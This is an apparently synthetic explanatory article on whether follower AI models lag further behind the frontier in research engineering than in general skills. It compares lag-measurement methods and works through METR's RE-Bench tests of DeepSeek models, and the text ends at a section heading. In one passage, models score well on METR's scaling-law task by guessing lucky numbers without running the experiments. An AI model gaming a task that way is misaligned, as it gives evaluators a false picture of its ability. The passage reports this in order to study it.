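# Do follower AI models lag further behind in AI research engineering than in other skills?

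## What is research engineering, and which models are followers?

Research engineering is the practical side of AI research: writing the code that trains a model, running experiments, speeding up software and reproducing published results. Until recently only people did this work. AI models now do part of it, often at the companies that build them, and some models are much better at it than others. Some developers reach a given level of capability months after the leaders. It is unclear whether those developers trail by more months in research engineering than in other skills, and there is little evidence on the question.

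A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of numbers called weights, or parameters. Training sets these weights. In the first stage, pretraining, software feeds the network a stretch of text, measures how badly the network predicts what comes next, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error (the "loss"). It repeats this for weeks on thousands of graphics chips, or GPUs. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well.

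### The working week

A research engineer's week involves less theory than outsiders tend to expect. She checks the graphs from an overnight run. She sets up an ablation, which means training the same small model twice, with and without one change, so that any difference in the result comes from that change. She reviews a colleague's code while she waits, then finds that a data-loading bug has made half the results unusable, and starts again. She also has to argue for her share of the GPUs.

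Research engineers try to improve measures like those METR examined for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a non-profit that tests AI models, and Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, let it look at internal records. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, AI systems building better AI systems), the blogger thezvi quotes the list of what METR saw. It includes the efficiency of Anthropic's training methods, how fully the company uses its chips, how cheaply it can run a finished model, and how much a model learns from a given amount of data.

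Models can now attempt a fair amount of that work. For example, the loss in a training run might fall smoothly and then suddenly shoot up. The cause could be a corrupt batch of text, a faulty chip, an arithmetic overflow, or a learning rate (the size of each shift to the weights) set too high. A model debugging the run reads the logs and the code, tries to reproduce the failure on a small scale, changes one thing and runs it again. The risk is that its patch removes the error message without fixing the cause.

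Writing a fast GPU kernel is a more straightforward job. A kernel is a small program that carries out an operation on the chip, such as multiplying two grids of numbers. Chips often spend longer fetching numbers from memory than doing arithmetic on them, so a fast kernel does several operations in one pass without sending the intermediate results back to memory. Checking a new kernel is fairly easy, since it has to return the same numbers as the old one, within rounding, in less time.

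Tuning a small model falls somewhere in the middle. A human or AI engineer has a fixed amount of computing time and chooses the learning rate, the mix of training text and the layout of the network, then measures the loss on text that wasn't used in training. Engineers use small models because full-size runs cost too much to repeat. They rely on changes that help the small model also helping the large one, which sometimes doesn't happen.

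Reproducing a paper is the messiest of these jobs because papers leave things out. Someone has to rebuild the method from a description, guess the missing settings, run the experiments and compare the results with the published ones. If the results don't match, they also have to work out whether the mistake is in the copy or the original.

Anthropic markets its newest model partly for this kind of work. In *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company recommends the model for research loops and writes that it "runs ablations, hill-climbs machine learning metrics" and checks its own changes. Hill-climbing means keeping each change that raises a score and dropping the rest. This is marketing copy, but it does describe the job. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, an 11-week METR investigation found that human researchers remain in control and use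 the models mostly as assistants, with some signs that models will soon contribute more on their own. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the preceding version, Fable 5.1, judged that model to be "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers".

### How it differs from exams and from ordinary software work

An exam question has a fixed answer, and the model answers it once. A researcher needs much of what exams test, such as mathematics and knowledge of what others have tried. She also needs to apply it over hours or days, through many steps that depend on one another.

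Small differences in error rate compound over long tasks. The Korean outlet OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지* works through the arithmetic for a job of twenty steps. If a model gets each step wrong 15% of the time, its chance of completing all twenty correctly is 0.85^20, or just under 4%. With a 5% error rate, the chance is 36%. Reducing the error rate to a third therefore makes the model about nine times as likely to finish the job. The calculation assumes that any one error is fatal and that errors are independent, and real systems do catch some of their own mistakes. Still, it shows how two models could perform similarly on short questions but very differently on long tasks. In July 2026, thezvi's *On Kimi K3* made the related observation that models anyone can download were relatively strongest on narrow and fairly easy coding tasks, while longer tasks matter more for automating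 AI research.

Research engineering overlaps much more with ordinary software work. Both kinds of engineer use the same editors and terminals, and a model that can't debug a web server probably can't fix a failing training run. The main difference is the feedback. A software engineer usually knows what the program should do and can test within minutes whether it does. A research engineer may wait a day for a noisy result, without knowing whether the improvement she is looking for exists. Her code can also run without errors and still produce meaningless results. For example, if some of the test questions have leaked into the training data, the code runs normally but the score is misleadingly high.

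Even the leading models rank differently from one skill to another. In the comparison that Anthropic published with Fable 5.2, the older Fable 5.1 beats OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 65.6% to 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, with tools allowed. On FrontierSWE v2, a test of software engineering, GPT-6 Astra wins by 65.5% to 56.3%. Neither test measures research engineering, but if exam scores don't predict the order on coding, it isn't safe to assume that either predicts the order on research engineering.

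### Benchmarks, agents and harnesses

Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierSWE are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored in a fixed way so that testers can compare models. A model only has to produce text to answer exam questions, but to do research engineering it has to work as an agent. An agent takes an action, gets the result and chooses the next action, until it finishes or runs out of time or money.

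A model can't do that without a harness (some people say scaffold), the software that gives it tools, memory and a loop for acting. When the model writes a command, the harness runs it on a real computer and feeds the output back. The harness also determines what happens when the conversation gets too long for the model to take in at once.

A benchmark score means little unless one knows which tools the model had. On Humanity's Last Exam without tools, OhmyNews reports 56.3 points for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 36.8 for V4.1-Flash, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. With web search and the ability to run code, the two are nearly tied, at 63.6 for Opus 5 and 63.9 for DeepSeek's model. OhmyNews concludes that Chinese models close most of the distance once they work in a loop with tools. That may be right, but another possible explanation is that web search supplies facts that DeepSeek's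 model lacks. Looking up facts is a small part of fixing a training run, so the result is weak evidence about research engineering.

A model's measured performance also depends on elicitation, the effort a tester puts into getting the model to perform as well as it can. A tester who has spent months adapting a harness to one company's models may not get the best performance out of another's.

### Who leads and who follows

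A frontier model is at or near the best measured capability on a given date. A follower model comes from a developer that reaches the same capability levels later. At the end of November 2026, the frontier models are American. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites the Intelligence Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Claude Fable 5.2 leads publicly available models with 65 points. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 47, and OpenAI, Google and Meta all have models in between.

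The table lists the newest releases from seven developers. The dates for Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba come from TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), and those for Moonshot and Tencent from the Vietnamese business site CafeF's *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?* (2026).

| Developer | Country | Newest models | Release (2026) | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | closed |
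| Google | US | Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen, Neon | 10–18 November | closed |
| OpenAI | US | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | 17 November | closed |
| Thinking Machines Lab | US | Inkling 2 Mini | late November | open |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen4-Max | 16 November | closed |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October | open since 4 November |
| Tencent | China | Hy4 | 4 November | promised |

Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, released GLM-5.4 in late November, but its larger GLM-5.5 is behind schedule, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

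These standings change quickly and depend on the test. In July, Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* after Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a front-end coding comparison. Four months later, K3's successor is 18 points behind on a broader measure. Model makers also report many of the scores themselves. CafeF reports a claim that Kimi K3.1 Pro beats Claude Opus 5.5 on 16 of 37 tests, but notes that the figures are Moonshot's and that no independent test had yet appeared.

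Leading developers may also have better models than the ones the public can use. When METR reported on 5 November, Anthropic had finished training three models since July that it had not released, according to The Indian Express. A comparison of public models leaves out such systems, even though the developer's own researchers can use them.

### Follower, Chinese and open-weight

People often use these words as if they picked out the same models. They don't. "Follower" is about timing and "Chinese" is about where the developer is. An open-weight model is one whose trained weights anyone can download. (Companies often say "open source" instead, which in AI mostly means open weights, as People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) explains. The training data and the training recipe usually stay private.)

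Studies of "open models", "Chinese models" and "followers" may all end up testing the same few systems. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) traces the split between open and closed models to business strategy: the leading American companies kept their models closed to sell access, while many Chinese companies, short of the best chips, gave their weights away and let outside developers help improve and test them. The strongest models that anyone can download are therefore Chinese, and they trail the frontier. Testers like these models because they can run them on their own machines without asking the developer.

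Some prominent models are exceptions. Alibaba said in August that it would release the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, but then kept Qwen4-Max closed, so a test that covers only downloadable models can miss a Chinese developer's best work. Inkling 2 Mini, an American open-weight model, scores 20 points on the Artificial Analysis index, far below the frontier. American companies with closed models can be followers too. In July, based on a preliminary and unofficial reading of another combined index, thezvi placed Kimi K3 behind OpenAI and Anthropic but ahead of Google, Meta and SpaceX.

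This matters because each label suggests a different cause. Suppose a Chinese open-weight model does badly on a research task. If the cause is a shortage of chips, the finding applies to Chinese developers whether or not they publish their weights. The US rule of 19 November is an example of such a cause, because it restricts Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips in overseas data centres. If the cause is only that the developer is behind, the finding should also hold for an American follower, but most of the available tests did not include one.

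### The two questions

A developer's lag is the number of months between the first frontier model to reach a score and the first follower model to reach it. A capability gap, by contrast, is the difference in score between two models on one date. A follower's excess lag is its lag on research engineering minus its lag on general benchmarks. If a follower matches the frontier's general score after seven months and the frontier's research-engineering score after eleven, its excess lag is four months.

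Do followers have an excess lag? If so, would it let a leader extend its lead, since a developer with better research models could use them to build its next models sooner?

Followers might lag further behind in research engineering than in other skills because the work involves long tasks, relies partly on unpublished know-how, and is expensive to train models for. Anthropic had METR cut most of its best evidence from the public assessment to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". But followers might not lag further behind, because a computer can score much of the work automatically, for example by measuring whether a kernel runs faster, and followers can train their models on anything a computer can score.

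## How far behind are followers in general, and how is that measured?

Judging whether follower models lag further behind in AI research engineering requires an estimate of how far behind they are in general, and those estimates vary a lot. For open-weight models released in 2026, they range from just over one month to about eight. Some of that spread reflects differences between the models, but much of it comes from the choice of tests and the method for converting scores into months.

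### Timing the crossing

The most direct method is threshold crossing. An analyst picks a score on a benchmark and measures the time between the first closed model reaching it and the first open model reaching it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview, a closed model released on 12 September 2024, passed several score thresholds on several benchmarks. DeepSeek R1, an open model, passed some of the same thresholds on 20 January 2025, so the lag at those thresholds was 4.3 months. The analyst repeats this for every five percentage points on many benchmarks and averages the results.

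Measuring the lag is hard because testers rarely run every model on every benchmark. If nobody tested the first model to reach a given score, the measured lag starts or ends too late. Scores are also noisy, so the first model to pass a threshold has often had a lucky run. Testers usually run more closed models than open ones, so closed models get more chances to pass early by luck, which makes the open models' lag look longer than it is.

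An average lag calculated only from the levels followers have already reached leaves out gaps that are still open. In July 2026, two government testing bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested whether Moonshot's Kimi K3 could build working attacks from 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, while the strongest models achieved it on 20 of the 41 on average. K3 was clearly behind, but nobody could say by how many months because no follower had yet matched the strongest models' result.

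Frontier models are also released at intervals, so a follower's score usually falls between those of two frontier models. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) placed Kimi K3 between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI released a month apart. The lag is 5.3 months if counted from the weaker model's release and 4.4 months if counted from the stronger's. Fitting a straight line through each country's best models and measuring the time between the lines gives 6.1 months.

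### Turning scores into ability

Item response theory is a way to combine many tests. Psychologists developed it for human exams, where it treats a result as a contest between a student's ability and a question's difficulty. For AI models, each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. Its chance of success rises to 73% if its ability is one unit higher and falls to 27% if it is one unit lower. The analyst starts with a grid of which models solved which tasks, then uses a program to find the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce it. The models don't all have to take the same tests, as long as the tests overlap enough.

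The formula is easier to interpret in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The logarithm of the odds is θ − δ. If two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out, so the difference in their log-odds is the difference in their abilities.

CAISI (2026) used this method to evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro. It fitted results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to five fields: cyber security, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, on a scale where 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, fits a similar model for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch's version also estimates how sharply each benchmark separates models of similar ability.

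### Why percentage points mislead

The table takes six of CAISI's results for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro and converts each gap into log-odds.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | hacking puzzles | 71% | 32% | 39 | 1.6 |
| PortBench | rewriting a program in another language | 78% | 44% | 34 | 1.5 |
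| ARC-AGI-2 | abstract visual puzzles | 79% | 46% | 33 | 1.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | graduate-level science questions | 96% | 90% | 6 | 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | fixing bugs in real software | 81% | 74% | 7 | 0.4 |
| FrontierScience | olympiad and research-level science | 79% | 74% | 5 | 0.3 |

The gap on PortBench is almost six times the gap on GPQA in percentage points, but only one and a half times as large in log-odds. The two measures differ because scores can't exceed 100%, so the same gain in log-odds adds fewer points near the top. A gain of one unit takes a model from 50% to 73%, but from 90% to only 96%. For the same reason, the GPQA gap is more than twice the SWE-Bench Verified gap in log-odds, although the two are nearly equal in percentage points.

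Log-odds have problems too, because they depend on a handful of questions when scores are close to 100%. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the GPQA scores to one decimal place, 95.5% and 90.4%. Using these instead of the rounded scores reduces the log-odds gap from 1.0 to 0.8, though the decimals make no difference on PortBench. The standard errors on GPQA are 1.5 and 2.1 points, which are large relative to a gap of 5 points.

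Averaging over easy and hard tasks also makes differences in ability look smaller. Suppose two models always pass the easy half of a test, but on the hard half one succeeds 50% of the time and the other 10%. The stronger model's odds of success are nine times better on the hard half, but only about two and a half times better on the whole test, where the scores are 75% and 55%. This is one reason CAISI's overall scores imply a bigger difference, about 14-fold in odds, than any row of the table. PortBench also awards partial credit, so treating its score as a chance of success is only an approximation.

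A bigger problem is that neither measure is in months. Converting a gap to months requires knowing how fast the frontier moved on that test. Suppose frontier models gain one unit of log-odds every four months on research tasks and every eight months on exams. A follower six months behind on both would trail by 1.5 units on research tasks and 0.75 on exams. Its research gap would be twice as wide even though its excess lag would be zero. A follower may therefore look especially weak at research engineering on one date only because the frontier has been improving quickly there.

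News reports often skip this step. In October 2026, Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported a Bloomberg Intelligence calculation based on the LiveBench benchmark, where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model 83.4. The gap had been 15% earlier in the year. The 3% figure doesn't show whether the gap narrowed because DeepSeek was catching up, because the leaders had little room left to improve on the test, or both.

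### Looking back and looking forward

Nearly all published lags are backward-looking, meaning they measure how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level. Estimating how long a lead will last requires the forward-looking lag, which is the time until followers reach the frontier's current level. The two are equal if leaders and followers improve at the same steady pace. If the leaders jump ahead, the forward-looking lag grows immediately, but the backward-looking lag doesn't change until a follower gets close to the new level.

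Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, was such a jump. scaling01 estimated its ECI at 161, far above Kimi K3's 155.5, so Mythos had no effect on K3's backward-looking lag of about five months. Catching up with Mythos might take longer. scaling01 extended the trend of the best Chinese models and found that it would reach 161 in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos. Moonshot's own steeper trend would get there in about 8.6 months. These forecasts have wide margins (8.7 to 14.4 months for the national trend), and the Mythos score is itself converted from Anthropic's in-house version of the index.

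Release dates distort both measures because developers use their models before releasing them. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before its release. Followers also have internal models, so these delays partly cancel out. They cancel out less when a leader withholds finished models, as Anthropic has done.

### Epoch's four months, which could be six

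In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged by an average of three months, or about 7 ECI points, since January 2023. In an update covering January to May 2026, it estimated the lag at four months, or 8 points.

Those two numbers seem inconsistent. Epoch AI also finds that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points take almost seven months. Epoch compares the 8 points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

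The explanation is how Epoch decides that a model has caught up. For each day, its analysts take the best open-weight model available and find the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better. To judge significance, they repeatedly resample the benchmark scores and recalculate the index. If the open model beats an earlier leader in at least 5% of the resamples, it counts as having plausibly caught up with that leader, so a model can pass even if it probably hasn't caught up. When Epoch instead required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the leader's, the average lag rose from four months to six, which is close to what the points imply.

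Four months is therefore a generous reading of the evidence, and six months is the better figure to compare with estimates that match models by their central scores. The scores are also uncertain. In Epoch's table, Kimi K2.6 has an ECI of 151.6 with an interval from 148 to 159, which is wider than the 8-point gap under study.

Epoch AI also estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. This average lag is longer than the open-weight figure, partly because the best open models early in that period were often American, such as Meta's Llama, and Chinese developers were further behind.

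### One model, several lags

CAISI estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro is about eight months behind, the longest lag among recent estimates. In CAISI's tests, the model, released in April 2026, performed much like GPT-5 from August 2025. On the results DeepSeek chose to publish, it looks about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing the results, so it couldn't have picked tests because DeepSeek did badly on them. V4 did worse on several tests that DeepSeek's report left out, including PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and the hacking puzzles.

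Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, is the best case for comparing methods because three groups measured it separately. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis index. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two kinds of hacking test, and CAISI estimated the model's overall and cyber ability.

| Who measured GLM-5.2 | On what | Closest frontier model | Lag |
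|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI | short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | cyber benchmarks combined | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |
| CAISI | all benchmarks combined | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
| AISI | long simulated cyberattacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

Every row covers the same model, but the lag doubles from the top row to the bottom. yaroslavvb also measures the lag from the first closed model that scored at least as high as GLM-5.2, which gives the shortest lag when scores rise in jumps as new models come out.

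Estimates of Kimi K3's lag show a similar spread. scaling01 found it 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI. scaling01 trusts the ECI more, because agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index and its weights don't account for how hard each test is. That is a fair complaint if the aim is to measure general ability. But the ECI figure for K3 was scaling01's own preliminary calculation, based partly on scores that Moonshot had reported. It also included PostTrainBench, a test of training language models, so this baseline for general ability already contained a little research engineering. thezvi separately judged K3 to be at least four months behind, with a median guess of six.

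Rankings go out of date even faster than lag estimates. K3 fell from third on the Artificial Analysis index in July to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

### Public and private tests

Anyone can read the questions in a public benchmark, so some may end up in a model's training data by accident. Developers may also adjust a model to raise its score on a well-known test without making it better at anything else. A private benchmark keeps its questions secret to prevent both problems.

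A 2026 analysis of about 110 threshold crossings on 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private, found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. Epoch AI also cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively, which would make the true gap wider than its index suggests. GLM-5.2 fits this pattern. Z.ai described its coding ability as between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench, a private benchmark that CAISI wrote, CAISI measured 41.7% for GLM-5.2 and 60.7% for Opus 4.8.

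Part of the extra lag on private tests may come from how testers run open models. Owners of private tests don't want to send their questions to the model's developer, so they often use a copy hosted by another company that promises not to keep the data, as METR and Epoch AI do. These hosts sometimes serve a slightly broken copy because of a software bug or a wrong setting, and a small loss of quality is hard to notice. Closed models don't have this problem because their developers supply them directly or through official partners.

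CAISI avoids the problem by downloading the weights and running the models on its own cloud servers. It then checks that it can reproduce a score the developer has reported. For GLM-5.2, it used a compressed version of the weights because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its own users. Some differences in setup remain. Scores on the mathematics tests fell by 5 to 10% when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends.

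Private tests can also leak to the developers of closed models. OpenAI has had access to parts of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and testers have sent ARC-AGI puzzles through closed developers' servers. If closed models gained from this, they crossed thresholds early, and the measured lag on those tests is too long. The true lag on private tests could therefore be somewhat below 8 to 10 months, though leaks and bad hosting probably don't explain the whole difference from public tests. CAISI does its own hosting and still found a lag of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

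The 17-benchmark analysis also sorted the tests by skill. Reasoning had the longest lag, but all three reasoning tests were private, so the longer lag could come from the skill or from the tests being private. There were too few crossings to tell which, or to rank the skills by lag.

### The evidence from cyber security

Cyber security is the only skill for which several groups have measured a separate lag. Like research engineering, it involves code, many steps and feedback from a computer.

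AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks across four levels of difficulty. GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months earlier at every level. The long test, a simulated attack on a company network, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished level with the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a frontier model from five months earlier on the short tasks, but on the network attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and hadn't been at the frontier of cyber ability even when it was new.

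The longer lag on longer tasks would make sense if followers struggle to keep a plan going for hours, a skill research engineering also needs. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has only a few of these simulated networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of its plan. AISI made little effort to elicit the open models' best performance, so its lag estimates may be slightly too long, and it warns against applying them to other skills.

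A month later, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in the same simulation, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI didn't convert these results into a lag in months.

Whether followers are catching up may depend on the skill being measured. AISI puts the lag on cyber tasks at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for the models it tested through most of 2025. In the 17-benchmark analysis, which covers general skills, the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and has grown since, on both public and private tests.

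More recent figures are at the upper end. In October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier on a cyber version of the ECI. Epoch AI originally built that index from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can write attacks. A month earlier, Epoch AI had found a lag of about 7 months in working out from photographs how to assemble IKEA furniture. At the end of November, Tom's Hardware cited a September estimate by Mozilla of three to six months for open-weight models in general. It suggested that chip controls and tighter defences against copying could stretch the lag to nine months, though that figure is a projection.

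### Measuring an excess lag fairly

If a follower's research-engineering lag minus its general lag is negative, the follower is closer to the frontier in research engineering than in other skills.

For GLM-5.2, we can do the same subtraction with cyber skills in place of research engineering, taking the overall lag from the cyber lag. On CAISI's figures, the cyber lag is about four months and the overall lag about six, so the excess is minus two months. With AISI's simulated network attacks as the cyber test, the excess is plus one month, so the sign depends on which cyber test we use. CAISI's overall score also includes the cyber benchmarks, which makes any real difference between the two lags look smaller.

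A fair comparison between the lag in research engineering and the general lag has to use the same models for both. Subtracting DeepSeek V4 Pro's general lag from Kimi K3's research lag would mostly measure the difference between DeepSeek and Moonshot. The comparison also has to measure both lags on the same dates, since lags change within a year, and use tests that are both public or both private. A follower with no special weakness in research engineering might be 9 months behind on a private research test and 5 months behind on a public general test. It would then appear to have an excess lag of 4 months, only because one test was private and the other public. If the research test were public and the general test private, the same follower would seem unusually good at research.

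The copy of the open model and the rule for converting scores to months should also stay the same. Epoch's switch from a lenient rule to a strict one added two months to the lag by itself. Even with these controls, a single follower's lag is uncertain by about a month or more, because leading developers often release models that far apart. Subtracting one lag from another adds their uncertainties. An extra lag of one month in one model would therefore be impossible to tell from zero, but an extra four months in several models on matched tests would be hard to attribute to measurement error.

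## What did the first side-by-side tests, on DeepSeek models, find?

In early 2025, METR tested two DeepSeek models on general agent tasks and on research engineering. Both lagged American models by roughly four months more on research engineering than on the general tasks. The DeepSeek models are nearly two years old, and today's models can do far longer tasks. But the tests are still the clearest early evidence of an extra lag in research engineering, because one organisation tested the same models on both kinds of work.

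DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is V3's underlying model with extra training to reason at length before it answers. According to METR's *Evaluation reports*, METR published its results for V3 on 12 February and for R1 on 5 March, and DeepSeek was not involved in either test.

### How RE-Bench works

METR's research-engineering test, RE-Bench, has seven open-ended tasks. In each, as METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* describes, a human or AI engineer starts with a working program and has limited time to improve it. The starting program scores 0, and an expert's solution, which took much longer than eight hours, scores 1. If the starting program had an error rate of 10% and the expert's had 5%, getting the error rate down to 6% would score 0.8 on a linear scale.

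To measure how well people do, METR had 61 machine-learning experts make 71 eight-hour attempts. It recruited them from its staff's professional contacts, applicants for its research jobs, and graduate students. They were allowed to use AI assistants, and their average score was 0.64.

One of the tasks is a small scaling-law experiment. A scaling law is a formula that predicts how a model's loss will fall as the model and its training run get bigger. An engineer doing this task trains a series of tiny models, plots their loss against their size, and fits a curve. She extends the curve to predict which settings will work best in a much larger run, then submits her predictions. She has to decide how to divide her computing time among the runs. Very small runs take little computing time, so she can do many of them, but they are further from the size she is trying to predict.

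An AI agent can skip this task's experiments and guess, and METR found that models often scored well by picking lucky numbers. Luck matters even more when only the best of many attempts counts, which is how METR tested the DeepSeek models. METR therefore dropped the task and used the other six.

On those six, R1 could run Python and shell commands and check its score as it went. METR gave it separate runs of 30 minutes and kept the best result, so a one-hour budget meant two runs and a 16-hour budget meant 32. If a single run has a chance q of reaching some score, the chance that at least one of k runs reaches it is

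1 − (1 − q)^k.

If R1 gets a result in 5% of runs, it has a 10% chance of getting it at least once in two runs and an 81% chance in 32. Keeping only the best run is a fair way to use a model when a computer can score the results, since a user could do the same. METR estimated human scores beyond eight hours similarly, by taking the better of two experts' attempts as a 16-hour result.

### What METR found

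The general test had 76 tasks that take people between five minutes and eight hours. They cover software engineering, hacking, AI research and the skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers. For each model, METR fitted a curve relating the chance of success to the time a human expert needs. In simplified form, the curve is

p = σ(a − b log t),

where t is the human time, σ is the same S-shaped function used in item response theory, and a and b are the numbers that best fit the model's successes and failures. The time at which p equals 50% is the model's time horizon. R1's horizon was slightly over 35 minutes and V3's was slightly under 33.

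That put R1 just above OpenAI's o1-preview on general tasks. On RE-Bench, METR judged R1 comparable to the older GPT-4o and far behind OpenAI's o1 and the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With 16 hours per task, R1 did about as well as an expert at the 28th percentile. It needed that long to match what o1 achieved in one hour.

V3 also lagged further behind on RE-Bench than on general tasks. According to PulseAugur's *METR*, a machine-written digest of METR's reports, V3 was level with the original June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on general tasks, but on RE-Bench it was only comparable to Claude 3 Opus, released that March.

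The small difference between R1 and V3 surprised METR. In DeepSeek's own results, R1 beat V3 by 30 percentage points on LiveCodeBench and 38 on Codeforces, two sets of programming puzzles. But R1's extra training added only two or three minutes to the horizon on METR's general tasks and made a marginal difference on RE-Bench. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, improved on GPT-4o by much more on the general tasks. Anyone judging DeepSeek's progress by programming puzzles would have greatly overestimated its models' research-engineering skill.

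### Working out the excess lag

We can turn these matches into lags using release dates. R1 came out 4.3 months after o1-preview, its match on general tasks, and 8.3 months after GPT-4o (released 13 May 2024), its match on RE-Bench. The excess lag is the difference, 4.0 months. V3 lagged by just over six months on general tasks and almost ten on RE-Bench, an excess of about three and a half months.

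METR's general tasks all require the model to act as an agent, so they aren't quite a general benchmark. But ordinary benchmarks give the same answer, because R1 also matched o1-preview at several score thresholds on those.

R1's release date doesn't affect its excess lag, because moving the date would change both lags by the same amount and leave the difference between them unchanged. The 4.0 months are the time between the releases of GPT-4o and o1-preview. The result therefore depends only on which American models we choose as R1's equals, and other reasonable choices change it a lot.

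| R1's match on general tasks | R1's match on RE-Bench | Excess lag | Why one might choose this pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | GPT-4o | 4.0 months | METR's summary names both |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | GPT-4o | 5.3 months | this Claude was clearly ahead of R1 on general tasks, and o1-preview was slightly behind |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | GPT-4o | 1.2 months | V3 matched this Claude with almost the same horizon as R1 |
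| o1-preview | Claude 3 Opus | at least 6.3 months | METR's results section places R1 below Claude 3 |

The third row shows that matching models by release date is crude. In an update to its method, METR (2026) estimated that the frontier's time horizon on its original task suite had doubled every 109 days since 2024. At that pace, going from 33 to 35 minutes takes about nine days, but the matches for V3 and R1 on general tasks are almost three months apart. METR's changes to its task list between the two reports may explain some of that gap, but the main reason is that frontier models come out months apart.

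The last row comes from an inconsistency in the R1 report. In the summary, METR calls R1's performance on RE-Bench comparable to GPT-4o's. In the results section, it says R1 scored lower than GPT-4o, Claude 3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. If "Claude 3" means Claude 3 Opus, R1 was at least 10.6 months behind on research engineering. The two passages could both be right if the scores were so close that the order didn't mean much.

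The excess lag is positive in every pairing, but it ranges from about one month to more than six, which is too wide a range for a precise estimate.

### How much weight the result can bear

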